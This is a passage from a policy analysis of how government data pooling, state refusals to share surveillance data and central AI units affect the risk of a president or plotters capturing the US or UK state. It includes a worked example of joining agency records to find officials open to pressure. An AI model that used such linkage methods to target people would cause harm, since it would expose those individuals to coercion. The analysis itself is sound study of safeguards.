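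The agent could instead follow the courts. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that, unlike morality, the law has established ways to settle disagreements about what it means. Following the courts works well when a court has already decided the question. But a court can take weeks or years to decide a new question, while the searches could be finished in a day, and nobody will sue over searches they don't know about.

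A reasonable compromise would have agents refuse only what is plainly unlawful, such as defying a court order or arresting legislators for how they voted. In doubtful cases, they could require a named official to approve the action and send a record to someone outside the agency. A careful president could still get many doubtful orders through, but he would need officials to approve them, and those officials would know that a later administration might hold them responsible.

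### The same ten agencies against two captors

Suppose a group of FBI officials planning a coup wants the tax records of several judges. They have no authority over the IRS, so an IRS employee can refuse their request without risking her job, and can ask her manager whether it is genuine. If the president wants the same records, the request comes from her own commissioner, her manager has already approved it, and refusing may end her career.

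In the model of ten systems, suppose the officials have a 20% chance of getting each agency to cooperate, the president has an 80% chance, and both need six of the ten. The officials would succeed 20% of the time with one shared system but only 0.6% of the time with ten separate systems. Separate systems would raise the president's chance of success from 80% to 97%, because he can expect about eight agencies to cooperate and needs only six.

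Fragmentation would restrain the president much more if he needed all ten agencies, because any one of them could stop him by refusing. His chance of success would then be 11%. He is unlikely to need every agency, but he may need particular ones, such as the IRS for tax records and Homeland Security for immigration records. If another office already had copies of both, neither agency could keep the records from him by refusing.

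## Pooling the records held by federal agencies

A model can identify or rank people only from records it can reach. If an agency connects a tax database to its chatbot, staff can use the chatbot to look for people in debt, even though nobody has changed the model.

American law has long kept the most revealing federal records separate. The IRS holds tax returns, the Social Security Administration holds earnings and benefit records, the Department of Health and Human Services holds Medicare claims, and the Department of Homeland Security holds immigration files. Since March 2025, the Trump administration has been combining some of these records.

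### The laws that kept records apart

In the 1960s, officials proposed a federal data centre that would combine the records of many agencies, probably linking them by Social Security number. The public outcry led to congressional hearings and eventually to the Privacy Act of 1974, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

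The act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without consent unless an exception applies. The agency's own staff may see the record if they need it for their duties. Other agencies may receive it for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Other exceptions cover some law enforcement requests, court orders and Congress. An agency must publish a notice describing each system of records and its routine uses, and must give the public 30 days to comment before a new use begins. But agencies write their own lists of routine uses, and a court may never examine what an agency calls "compatible" unless somebody sues.

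In 1988 Congress set rules for computer matching, in which agencies automatically compare two sets of records, for instance to find people drawing benefits they aren't entitled to. The agencies must sign a written agreement before they match records. The law states that nothing in it authorises a national data bank that merges different agencies' records. This is weaker than a ban, since another statute could authorise such a data bank.

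Two kinds of record have stricter protection. The Social Security Act prohibits federal employees from disclosing many Social Security numbers and related records. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps taxpayers' information confidential, and Congress tightened that protection after the Nixon-era abuses. To get a taxpayer's address from the IRS for a criminal investigation, an agency must already have an address for that person and must explain why the information is relevant to the case. It therefore can't lawfully ask for everyone's address and decide later whom to investigate.

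### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025) to remove barriers between agencies' data. The order gives detecting fraud and overpayments as a reason. Agency heads had to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and authorise agencies to share and consolidate them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). They also had to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The White House didn't have to open its own records, because the order's definition of an agency excludes the Executive Office of the President.

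An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the privacy laws remained in force. A later president could also withdraw the order. U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), which Representative Houchin introduced in December 2025, would write the order into law.

### DOGE at Social Security and the personnel office

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sought access to Social Security's records, which cover most Americans, to look for fraud. Unions and a retirees' group sued. The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access* reports that Judge Ellen Hollander blocked the access, calling it "a fishing expedition", and that the federal appeals court for the region voted nine to six to leave her order in place. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge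 Says* reports that the case was still going on a year later, and that the challengers were entitled to collect evidence on whether DOGE had ignored the judge's orders.

More is known about the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal employees. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, it gave 20 people associated with DOGE access to at least 14 systems, nearly always as administrators. It also temporarily locked out some of its own database administrators, who might have been the first to notice misuse. The government said DOGE needed the access to modernise the systems, but a former deputy technology chief testified that he had worked on modernisation at two agencies without seeing the personal data, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

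Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken the Privacy Act because it hadn't shown that the DOGE staff needed the records. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reported that an internal investigation found no evidence that the staff had copied the plaintiffs' data out of OPM's systems. By the time of the ruling, the access had ended and DOGE's temporary organisation had expired, though the related U.S. DOGE Service continued.

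### Tax records for immigration enforcement

In the summer of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully. The IRS released 47,289 records, about 4% of that number, before a judge blocked the practice.

The IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postal code, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The IRS processed requests with entries such as "unknown address". Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reported that ICE named the same contact for every request. Spending one minute on each request, forty hours a week, would have taken that person more than ten years.

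On 8 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. It warned the IRS that staff who wilfully and unlawfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The two agencies may still exchange information if they meet the law's conditions. The New Republic's *Judge Rules Trump's Defense of IRS-ICE Agreement Is "Weak Sauce"* reported that DOGE appears to have been involved in the agreement, and that a court ordered DOGE in August to disclose its communications about the deal.

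### SAVE, from benefit checks to voter rolls

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE, began under a 1986 law to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Until 2025 it used limited records from the departments of Homeland Security, State and Justice. Then a second executive order, signed five days after the one on silos, directed Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration to help states check the citizenship of voters.

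The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May 2025 to connect SAVE to Social Security's master files, which contain names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, and signs of citizenship. They launched the new version a week later without notifying the public or inviting comment. It covered citizens born in the United States and let states submit whole voter rolls at once. States ran tens of millions of voter records through it, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

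Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expansion on 22 June 2026 for violating the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. When the government asked her to suspend the ruling, she complained that it was now disputing that the Social Security Act forbade the disclosure, which it had already conceded (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026)). The D.C. Circuit left the ruling in force on 4 September (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026)).

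Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three. The majority thought the challengers' claims "likely lack merit" because immigration law requires the federal government to answer states that want to verify a voter's citizenship, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The suspension lasts until the appeals end, according to the docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), so Homeland Security may use the expanded system until then. In August, in *Trump v. California*, the Court had also allowed the department, for now, to compile a citizenship list for each state.

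### What a join reveals

Suppose a captor wants to find officials who could expose him and would have trouble resisting pressure. Three agencies hold the records below, which they collected lawfully and filed under Social Security numbers. The people are invented.

| Number ends in | Personnel office | Tax agency | Immigration agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Lawyer for an inspector general | Owes $40,000, pays monthly | Sponsoring her husband's green card |
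| 2286 | Auditor for an inspector general | No debt | No file |
| 5903 | Payroll clerk | Owes $6,000 | No file |

One short database command can join the three files using the number they share. The combined record shows that the lawyer investigates wrongdoing, can't afford to lose her salary and has a husband whom the government might deport. None of the three agencies could learn all this from its own records.

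A join can also turn long lists into a short one. Say the government has two million employees, of whom 10,000 do oversight work, 100,000 owe tax and 40,000 are sponsoring a relative. If these facts are unrelated, only about ten people appear on all three lists, which is few enough for a captor to put pressure on.

If he has to persuade each agency separately, the number of agencies protects those ten people. Plotters with a 20% chance of getting each agency to cooperate, the odds used earlier for plotters at the FBI, would obtain all three files less than 1% of the time. If one office held a pooled copy and their chance there was the same, they would obtain them 20% of the time. For a president with an 80% chance at each agency, pooling would raise the chance of getting all three from 51% to 80%. Pooling helps both, but it removes far more of the protection against the plotters.

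### Matching records without a shared number

Many records have no Social Security number, so software has to judge whether two similar entries describe the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969. In a simple form, it multiplies the odds of a match by a ratio for each field that agrees:

ratio = (chance of agreement if the records belong to one person) / (chance of agreement if they don't)

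Suppose a visitor log lists Katherine O'Neill and her date of birth, and software searches for her record in a database of 300 million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is hers are 1 to 300 million. Suppose a matching birth date multiplies those odds by 23,750, a matching surname by 900 and a matching first name by 180. If all three match, the odds are about 13 to 1, a 93% chance that the record is hers. If the database lists her as Kathy and the software treats that as a different name, the first name multiplies the odds by about 0.1 instead of 180, and the chance falls below 1%.

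Ordinary software can match "Kathy" with "Katherine" using a list of nicknames. AI is more useful for cases nobody has listed, such as a name transliterated from Arabic in three ways, an address in a scanned letter, or a caseworker's note that mentions "her brother in Tucson". It can also write the code that connects two badly documented databases, which might otherwise take engineers weeks. But AI will make some false matches. A benefits office has to care about these because it could cut off the wrong person's income, while a captor who only wants to frighten people can tolerate many more of them.

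### Fraud, error and targeting

The federal government has a strong reason to compare its agencies' records. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies separately reported about $162 billion in improper payments for the 2024 fiscal year, which include honest mistakes and payments with missing paperwork. Checking benefit claims against death records or reported income can catch some fraud and improper payments, and a clerk who can't see another agency's records may pay a dead person for years. Neither figure measures how much pooling would save, because many frauds leave no contradiction between two databases.

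In defending SAVE, the administration also told the Supreme Court that the system only reports whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship, that states decide whom to remove, and that wrongful removals are rare.

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still flag more people wrongly than correctly if the people it is looking for are rarer than its mistakes. If 1 in 10,000 registered voters is a noncitizen, and the system flags every noncitizen but also 1 in 1,000 citizens by mistake, about 91% of the people it flags will be citizens. Naturalized citizens are especially at risk, because an old record may still list them as foreign. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found at least 87 people in Texas whom SAVE had wrongly flagged, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*.

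Other federal lists of suspected noncitizens have also been unreliable. In Nevada, officials manually reviewed a list of nearly 16,000 names and narrowed it to 185, all of whom turned out to be citizens. NDTV's *Trump Tried To 'Interfere' In US Polls With 'Non-Citizen Voters' List* reported that in a Los Angeles County sample of 200 names from another list, 38.9% of the records that gave a birthplace listed one in the United States.

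Critics also object to using records for purposes other than the ones they were collected for. POGO, a watchdog group, argued that the order on silos served deportation more than efficiency. The later cases partly support this. People gave the IRS their addresses to pay tax, and ICE then used the IRS to look for them. Homeland Security also sent agents to homes in nine states to question people about citizenship and voting, until a judge halted the visits on 21 October.

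There is less evidence for the critics' most serious fear, that officials will use pooled records to target opponents. The known uses have mostly concerned immigrants and suspected noncitizen voters, not named critics of the president. But a leader attempting a self-coup would want to control elections. In October the Justice Department tried to make California set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people on a federal list, and the Supreme Court refused its request on the eve of the vote (CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to force California to separate mail ballots* (2026)). Officials could produce a similar list of donors to an opposition party by selecting a different column in the data.

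### Which barriers gave way

The technical barriers were separate databases, restricted accounts and mismatched records, and most of them disappeared quickly once the people in charge wanted them gone. A former technology chief at the personnel office testified that the office could grant new access within minutes, and SAVE's connection to Social Security went live a week after the agreement. Bad data remained an obstacle for longer, and may be one reason ICE got so few addresses for its 1.28 million requests. AI is likely to weaken that obstacle too.

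The privacy statutes were legal barriers that the administration couldn't repeal by itself, but they didn't physically stop anyone from moving data. The expanded SAVE ran for thirteen months before Judge Sooknanan struck it down, and her ruling was in force for about three months. Cote issued her final ruling on the personnel files more than nineteen months after the period of access she condemned. She wrote that all safeguards depend on "the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

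Tax secrecy held up best, probably because section 6103 sets conditions that a judge can easily check, such as whether ICE supplied an address. By contrast, lawyers can argue for years about whether a new use is "compatible" with an old one. Even so, the IRS first broke the rule tens of thousands of times. It had replaced individual review with an automated procedure, and a clerk approving each release would have seen the words "unknown address".

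A court also can't easily undo a transfer, because ICE staff may already have acted on an address or copied it elsewhere. In the personnel case, federal workers have asked Cote to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted, and she hasn't yet decided, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

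## States and cities that refuse to share surveillance data

If a state never hands over its records, nobody has to ask a court to get them back. States hold driver registries, voter rolls and benefit files, and local police run many of the country's cameras. The president can't fire governors and police chiefs who refuse to share this data, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can force them to help.

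### Anti-commandeering and its limits

In 1993 Congress told local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Jay Printz, a sheriff in Montana, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress can't make state or local officers carry out a federal programme, a principle known as the anti-commandeering rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the federal government would gain immense power if it could use the police of fifty states for free.

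In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the rule to legislatures. Federal law had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and ordering it not to. One of its reasons for the rule was that dividing power between Washington and the states protects liberty, which is close to the argument for dispersing government AI.

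A city can therefore decline to search its cameras for a federal agent. But the rule only protects the city from having to do the search, and the federal government has other ways to get the data.

Congress can attach conditions to grants to states if it states them clearly and doesn't coerce states into accepting them. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that threatening states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, was coercive. Federal investigators can also subpoena a state's records, much as they can a bank's, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

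Disclosure laws are harder to classify, because *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states merely to supply information. Under two federal immigration statutes, states may not stop their officials from sharing information about a person's immigration status. The Justice Department relied on both when it sued Maryland over its Community Trust Act in July 2026, according to JURIST's *DOJ sues Maryland for obstructing federal immigration enforcement* (2026). Similar arguments have fared poorly in court. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that one of the statutes covers immigration status but not home addresses or release dates, and in July 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit against Illinois.

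The anti-commandeering rule doesn't cover private companies at all. If a company has the data, a federal agency can simply buy it.

### From a camera in Renton to the Border Patrol

Suppose a car passes a police camera in Renton, Washington, in June 2025. The camera is part of a network from Flock Safety, the largest supplier of automated licence-plate readers. The camera photographs the car, and AI turns the picture into text, including the plate number, colour and make. The text goes into Flock's central database, where police can search for a plate, a bumper sticker or a roof rack. They can also list cars that visited a certain place or often travel together.

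Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities, while volunteer mappers have found about 110,000, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Each police department owns its readings and can keep them private or share them with named agencies, across its state or nationwide. The readings have thousands of owners, but they are all in one company's database, where a change of settings can open them to someone else.

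Washington State law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found that at least eight agencies in the state had nevertheless given the Border Patrol direct access to their data at some point in 2025. Researchers had asked 48 agencies for their sharing settings and search logs.

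The Border Patrol also searched the readings of at least ten departments that hadn't explicitly authorised it. One of them, Renton, listed no federal or out-of-state agencies in its settings, yet its log shows Border Patrol searches on 23 June with "usbp" as the reason. The researchers couldn't tell whether Flock had opened its whole network to the Border Patrol or whether departments had ticked a single box that allowed nationwide searches. Flock denies that any agency has "backdoor" access. Officials in Mountain View, California, also say that federal and state agencies accessed their cameras without consent, according to ABC7 News' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*.

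A federal agent without an account can ask a local officer to run a search. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. Police elsewhere searched Washington's cameras thousands of times, giving reasons such as "immigration". Such help is legal in many places, and more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026). A shared analysis office can also give federal agents access. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reported that analysts at a regional intelligence network ran improper searches of San Francisco's cameras.

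Someone trying to capture a government needs only one cooperative officer to track a car, so here having more separate agencies makes things worse. Suppose a city shares its license plate readings with 90 agencies, and each has a 3% chance of running an improper search for that person. The chance that at least one does is 94%. If the city shares with only five, the chance is 14%.

Three agencies in the study had no Border Patrol searches in their logs and no immigration searches by other police. The researchers thought this was because all three shared data only within the state, but their own table lists wider sharing for one of them. Renton's narrow settings hadn't protected it, so a department can't rely on its settings to know who has access.

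Police can also put a plate on a "hotlist", so that cameras send an alert whenever the car passes. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) raises the possibility that some police are using these alerts to scan for immigrants.

### Buying the readings instead

Flock says it has no contract with ICE, but ICE has bought license plate readings since 2021 through a $22.8 million contract with Thomson Reuters, which supplies data from Motorola's technology. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks $1.2 million contract to maintain nationwide license plate surveillance* reports that in November 2026 ICE announced plans for a four-month extension and withheld the description of the work.

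In its earlier specifications, ICE required at least 30 million new license plate scans a month, from at least 25 states and 24 of the 30 largest metropolitan areas. It also required that agents be able to upload up to 2,500 plates and receive alerts. The actual database may be larger or smaller than required. Thomson Reuters says its product shows past sightings and doesn't track vehicles in real time.

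A city can't withdraw camera readings it doesn't own. Shops and housing associations also have Flock cameras, and many give the police access to them. Yakima's police could search cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them outside Washington State.

### The Illinois audit and the changes that followed

Since 2023, Illinois has barred police from sharing license plate readings with anyone investigating out-of-state abortions or a person's immigration status. But in August 2025 Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, checked 12 local agencies and found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had access to Illinois cameras.

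Flock had been running a pilot programme with U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Wednesday Journal (2025) reported that, according to Giannoulias' office, Flock's own leaders hadn't known about it. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) cites 404 Media's reporting that CBP could search 80,000 cameras, including Illinois's. Newsday noted that Giannoulias didn't say CBP had been looking for immigrants, so the audit showed that CBP had access without establishing what it was searching for.

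A single arrangement at Flock bypassed the choices of many police departments and at least one state legislature. This was the kind of common cause that makes many separate systems count as one. Weeks later, Giannoulias found that police in Forest Park had shared license plate readings with CBP through another supplier, Motorola, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

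Flock paused its federal pilots across the country and promised to keep federal users out of statewide and nationwide searches (Flock Safety, 2025). In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), the company admitted that out-of-state police had been able to search some California networks in 2025, and that in some cases it could not determine why because its logs were too poor. Flock now stops California agencies from sharing data with federal or out-of-state agencies. It also blocks immigration searches automatically in California, while elsewhere an administrator has to switch the block on.

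Flock cut its recommended storage period from 30 days to seven in August 2026, though existing customers keep their current periods. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) also announced that cities could limit other agencies to searches for certain offences. By the end of the year, every police customer would have to use case codes and software that flags unusual searches. The Institute for Justice (2026), a civil liberties law firm, called the package "window dressing" because police still choose the storage period and audit themselves. An officer who wants to help ICE can also get around an offence filter by entering "stolen vehicle".

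Deleting data early is more reliable than refusing to share it, because nobody can share a reading that no longer exists. Washington state passed a law in March 2026 that limits storage of plate-reader data to 21 days (OPB, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*, 2026). In Connecticut, the plate-reader company Flock can't share readings for immigration enforcement (Braga, *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, 2026). The Gazette lists Arkansas, Idaho and Montana, all conservative states, among those with new laws to protect plate data.

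Some communities have cancelled their plate-reader contracts altogether. The Institute for Justice (2026) listed 284 cancelled contracts by October. Not all of them were with Flock, but even 284 would be less than 5% of the communities Flock says it serves.

A state may also have trouble getting its own cities to refuse. California is suing El Cajon, whose police interpret the law differently from the state and share license plate readings with other states. Flock has limited the city's permissions so that outsiders can't use them to see data from other Californian networks, according to ABC 10News' *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*. This protects other Californian cities, but it shows how much the state's refusal now depends on a company in another state.

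### Driver records and Nlets

A plate reading tells an agent where a car has been. To find its owner, the agent can use Nlets, a 50-year-old network that connects police to state driver registries. The agent enters the plate, Nlets passes the query to the state, and the state's computer returns the owner's name and address. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes immigration agents driving to places where they expect to find targets, looking up the cars they see, and checking the owners against their own files, a process that can take minutes.

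Nlets carried more than 290 million queries for driver data in the year to October 2025. ICE made 292,114 of them and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of ICE, made another 605,116, FedScoop reported. Together they made about 0.3% of the queries, few enough for a state to overlook. Many states hadn't known they were sharing data with ICE until Democrats in Congress told them, according to KUOW.

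By mid-November 2025, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York and Washington had blocked ICE from querying their records. Washington then rejected thousands of ICE queries, but CBP and HSI could still search its records. The state blocks agencies by the nine-character code that comes with each query, and the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2026) found that agents had started using other codes. It also verified 213 cases between August 2025 and early September 2026 in which agents arrested someone after looking up a plate in the state's registry, though some of those arrests came before the block.

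The administration has also challenged these refusals in court. It sued New York over a law that restricts immigration agencies' access to driver records, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in December 2025.

Senator Ron Wyden's office warned governors that 41 states share driver's licence photos through Nlets, and that federal agencies could analyse those photos with face recognition. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Homeland Security also planned to connect Nlets to SAVE, its citizenship database, partly to avoid connecting fifty state systems one at a time. Iowa and three other states agreed to help the administration get driver data through Nlets to search for noncitizen voters.

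### Food aid, Medicaid and voter rolls

In May 2025 the Agriculture Department told states to hand over the names, Social Security numbers and addresses of people who receive food aid, saying it needed them to find fraud. More than half of the states complied, and more than twenty others sued. That October a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the department from withholding money from the states that sued, because the demand probably violated the limits Congress had set on sharing these records.

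The states had less control over the records of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, because they already send them to a federal agency. In June 2025 that agency gave Homeland Security the records of millions of people. Twenty states sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the sharing in August. In December he let immigration officials have basic details, such as addresses, of people living in the country unlawfully, but not their health information.

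The Justice Department also asked most states for complete voter rolls, including driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, and sued many that refused. It relied partly on a 1960 civil rights law that lets the attorney general demand election records. By February 2026, judges in California, Oregon and Michigan, including a Trump appointee in Michigan, had dismissed its suits. The department appealed.

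| Records | How federal officials get them | What happened when states refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plate readings | They search a supplier's database | Access continued without many departments' consent in 2025; suppliers and states have since added blocks |
| Driver records | The state's computer answers a query | States blocked ICE's codes, but agents used others |
| Medicaid files | States have already sent them to Washington | A judge allowed some sharing |
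| Food-aid files | State officials have to send them | A judge protected the states that sued (October 2025) |
| Voter rolls | State officials have to send them | Judges dismissed three federal suits (by February 2026) |

Refusals held best when an official had to prepare and send a new file. A governor could tell the official not to send it, and the federal government then had to go to court before it got any data. When a computer answered requests automatically, or a supplier or federal agency already had the records, officials often learned of the sharing too late to stop it, and the state had to sue. The five disputes also differed in their legal merits, so they can't prove that the method of sharing explains the outcomes. But the pattern fits how quickly technical barriers between federal agencies gave way.

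To make its refusal to share data effective, a state should probably keep its own copy of sensitive data, delete it early and have someone approve each outside request. This would cost money and slow down urgent cases.

### Who commands the National Guard

States can also refuse to supply troops, since governors command the National Guard until the president calls it into federal service. Guard members then come under the president's command, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars them, like the Army, from enforcing civilian law.

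One statute lets the president call up the National Guard during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. President Trump used it in June 2025 to send about 4,000 of California's Guard members to Los Angeles over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. A federal judge ruled against Trump within days, but an appeals court let the deployment continue because it thought judges should largely defer to the president's view of the facts.

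Trump tried the same in Portland in late September and in Chicago in October. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, blocked him from using Oregon's Guard in Portland. When the administration turned to California's Guard, she blocked it from sending Guard members from any state. In Illinois, Trump called up about 300 of the state's Guard members and brought in about 200 from Texas, whose governor supported him. A judge stopped them from deploying.

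The Supreme Court refused to lift that block in *Trump v. Illinois* on 23 December 2025. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the military, not civilian federal officers. On that reading, the president could call up the Guard under this part of the statute only where the military was legally allowed to enforce federal law but was unable to. The government hadn't identified any law that allowed the military to do so in Illinois. Three justices dissented. A week later, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

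The ruling was preliminary, and it didn't concern the Insurrection Act, which gives presidents much broader power to use troops at home. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the Court's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military more. The ruling also doesn't stop a willing governor from helping. Republican governors sent Guard members to Washington, D.C., and Tennessee's governor agreed to a deployment in Memphis.

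The Guard is therefore a weak counterweight to a president. De Bruin's test requires a force that reports independently of the regular military, and a president can remove the Guard's independence by invoking the right statute. Fifty Guards under fifty governors would be a far more serious obstacle to a mutinous general, who has no such power.

### When states should share

Refusing to share data harms crime victims, because plate readers help police find kidnapped children, killers and stolen cars. Langley says Flock detected more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026 alone, though these are the company's own figures for its product. Fitzgerald reported that California's legislature passed tighter limits in 2025, but Newsom vetoed them, saying they could impede criminal investigations.

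The federal government also has to protect its agents. Maine, Washington, Oregon and Massachusetts refused to issue them undercover licence plates. The Department of Justice argues in *Justice Department Sues States for Denying Undercover License Plates* that this is unconstitutional and puts the agents in danger. A state that disagrees with immigration policy can also make work on drug trafficking harder, since the same officers may do both. Wyden and his colleagues reply that states could still review each request for driver records and share them case by case. That would probably work for most investigations, but not when a child was abducted an hour ago, unless someone can answer at once.

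States can abuse surveillance themselves. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion was legal, for a woman who had taken abortion medication. The office said it was worried about her welfare. According to International Business Times UK's *Police Could Use Nationwide License Plate Cameras to Track Women*, police records raise doubts about this, although nobody charged her over the medication. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reported nearly 50 documented cases of police misusing Flock.

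In 1957 Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to admit them. President Eisenhower called the Guard into federal service, which removed it from Faubus's control, and sent the Army to escort the students. If governors could refuse every federal demand, Faubus would have kept command of the Guard. The case for state control is therefore stronger when a president is defying the courts than when a governor is.

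### What a president would still need from the states

A president who wanted to pressure critics wouldn't need much data from the states. Federal agencies already hold tax, earnings, passport and immigration records, and can buy license plate readings that cover much of the country. Without state driver registries and city cameras, his staff would have older addresses and more gaps in their data, so finding people would take longer. That delay could matter in a fast-moving crisis, but much less in a self-coup that takes years.

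Elections are harder for the president to take over. States and counties register voters, run polling places and count ballots, and he can't replace the thousands of officials who do this. He could use federal data to produce a list of supposed noncitizens, but he would still need those officials, or a court, to act on it. Some officials would agree to help, and he might need only those in the states that decide a close election.

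He would also need people to carry out arrests and guard buildings. States and localities employ far more police officers than the federal government does, and ICE's reliance on more than 2,300 local departments suggests how useful they are. The anti-commandeering rule protects people largely by making the federal government do its own work, so it protects them less as that work takes less labor. An agent who can upload 2,500 license plates and wait for alerts no longer has to ask local officers to look out for those cars.

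## Central AI units in the United Kingdom and Singapore, and two federal systems

An American governor can refuse a federal request because the Constitution gives the states powers of their own. The United Kingdom and Singapore are unitary states, where the national parliament can take back any local body's powers. Both also have a central team that builds AI for the rest of the government. Germany and Australia are federations, like the United States. If a central AI team makes capture easier, the United Kingdom and Singapore should be at greater risk of it than Germany and Australia.

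A team that builds a chatbot may not have the authority to make officials use it, to connect it to sensitive records or to stop officials from using something else. Other people may have that authority, or nobody may have it.

### Britain's central team could build but not compel

Britain created the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 to move public services online. A newer team, the Incubator for AI (i.AI), builds AI tools for officials. It has about 60 people, according to its *About us* page, in a civil service of more than half a million. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that both teams moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2024. The move made the department look like a central AI ministry.

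In January 2025 the department launched a set of tools called Humphrey, named after the official in the sitcom *Yes Minister*. Redbox summarised policy papers and helped prepare briefings, Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debates, and Consult sorted the public's replies to consultations. By May 2026 the department had closed Redbox and Parlex, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The minister responsible told a parliamentary committee that more modern, widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots.

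Someone who had captured i.AI that spring would have gained very little. Parlex had just over 700 active users, the Incubator for AI reported. Neither Consult, which the department kept, nor Extract, another surviving tool, gives control over police or soldiers, though Consult could be used to give ministers a false picture of public opinion. More than 120 councils use Extract to digitise old planning records, according to the Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI*.

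Departments could also keep a tool after the centre had dropped it. The business department had spent two years adapting Redbox to its own needs. When i.AI retired the original code in December 2025, the department carried on with its version and renamed it (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*).

GDS had one real power over departments, which needed its approval for large purchases of software and equipment, according to CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Register. GDS could use this power to stop a department from buying a system, and perhaps to push it towards a product that other departments already had, but this falls well short of the power to order officials to use a particular model.

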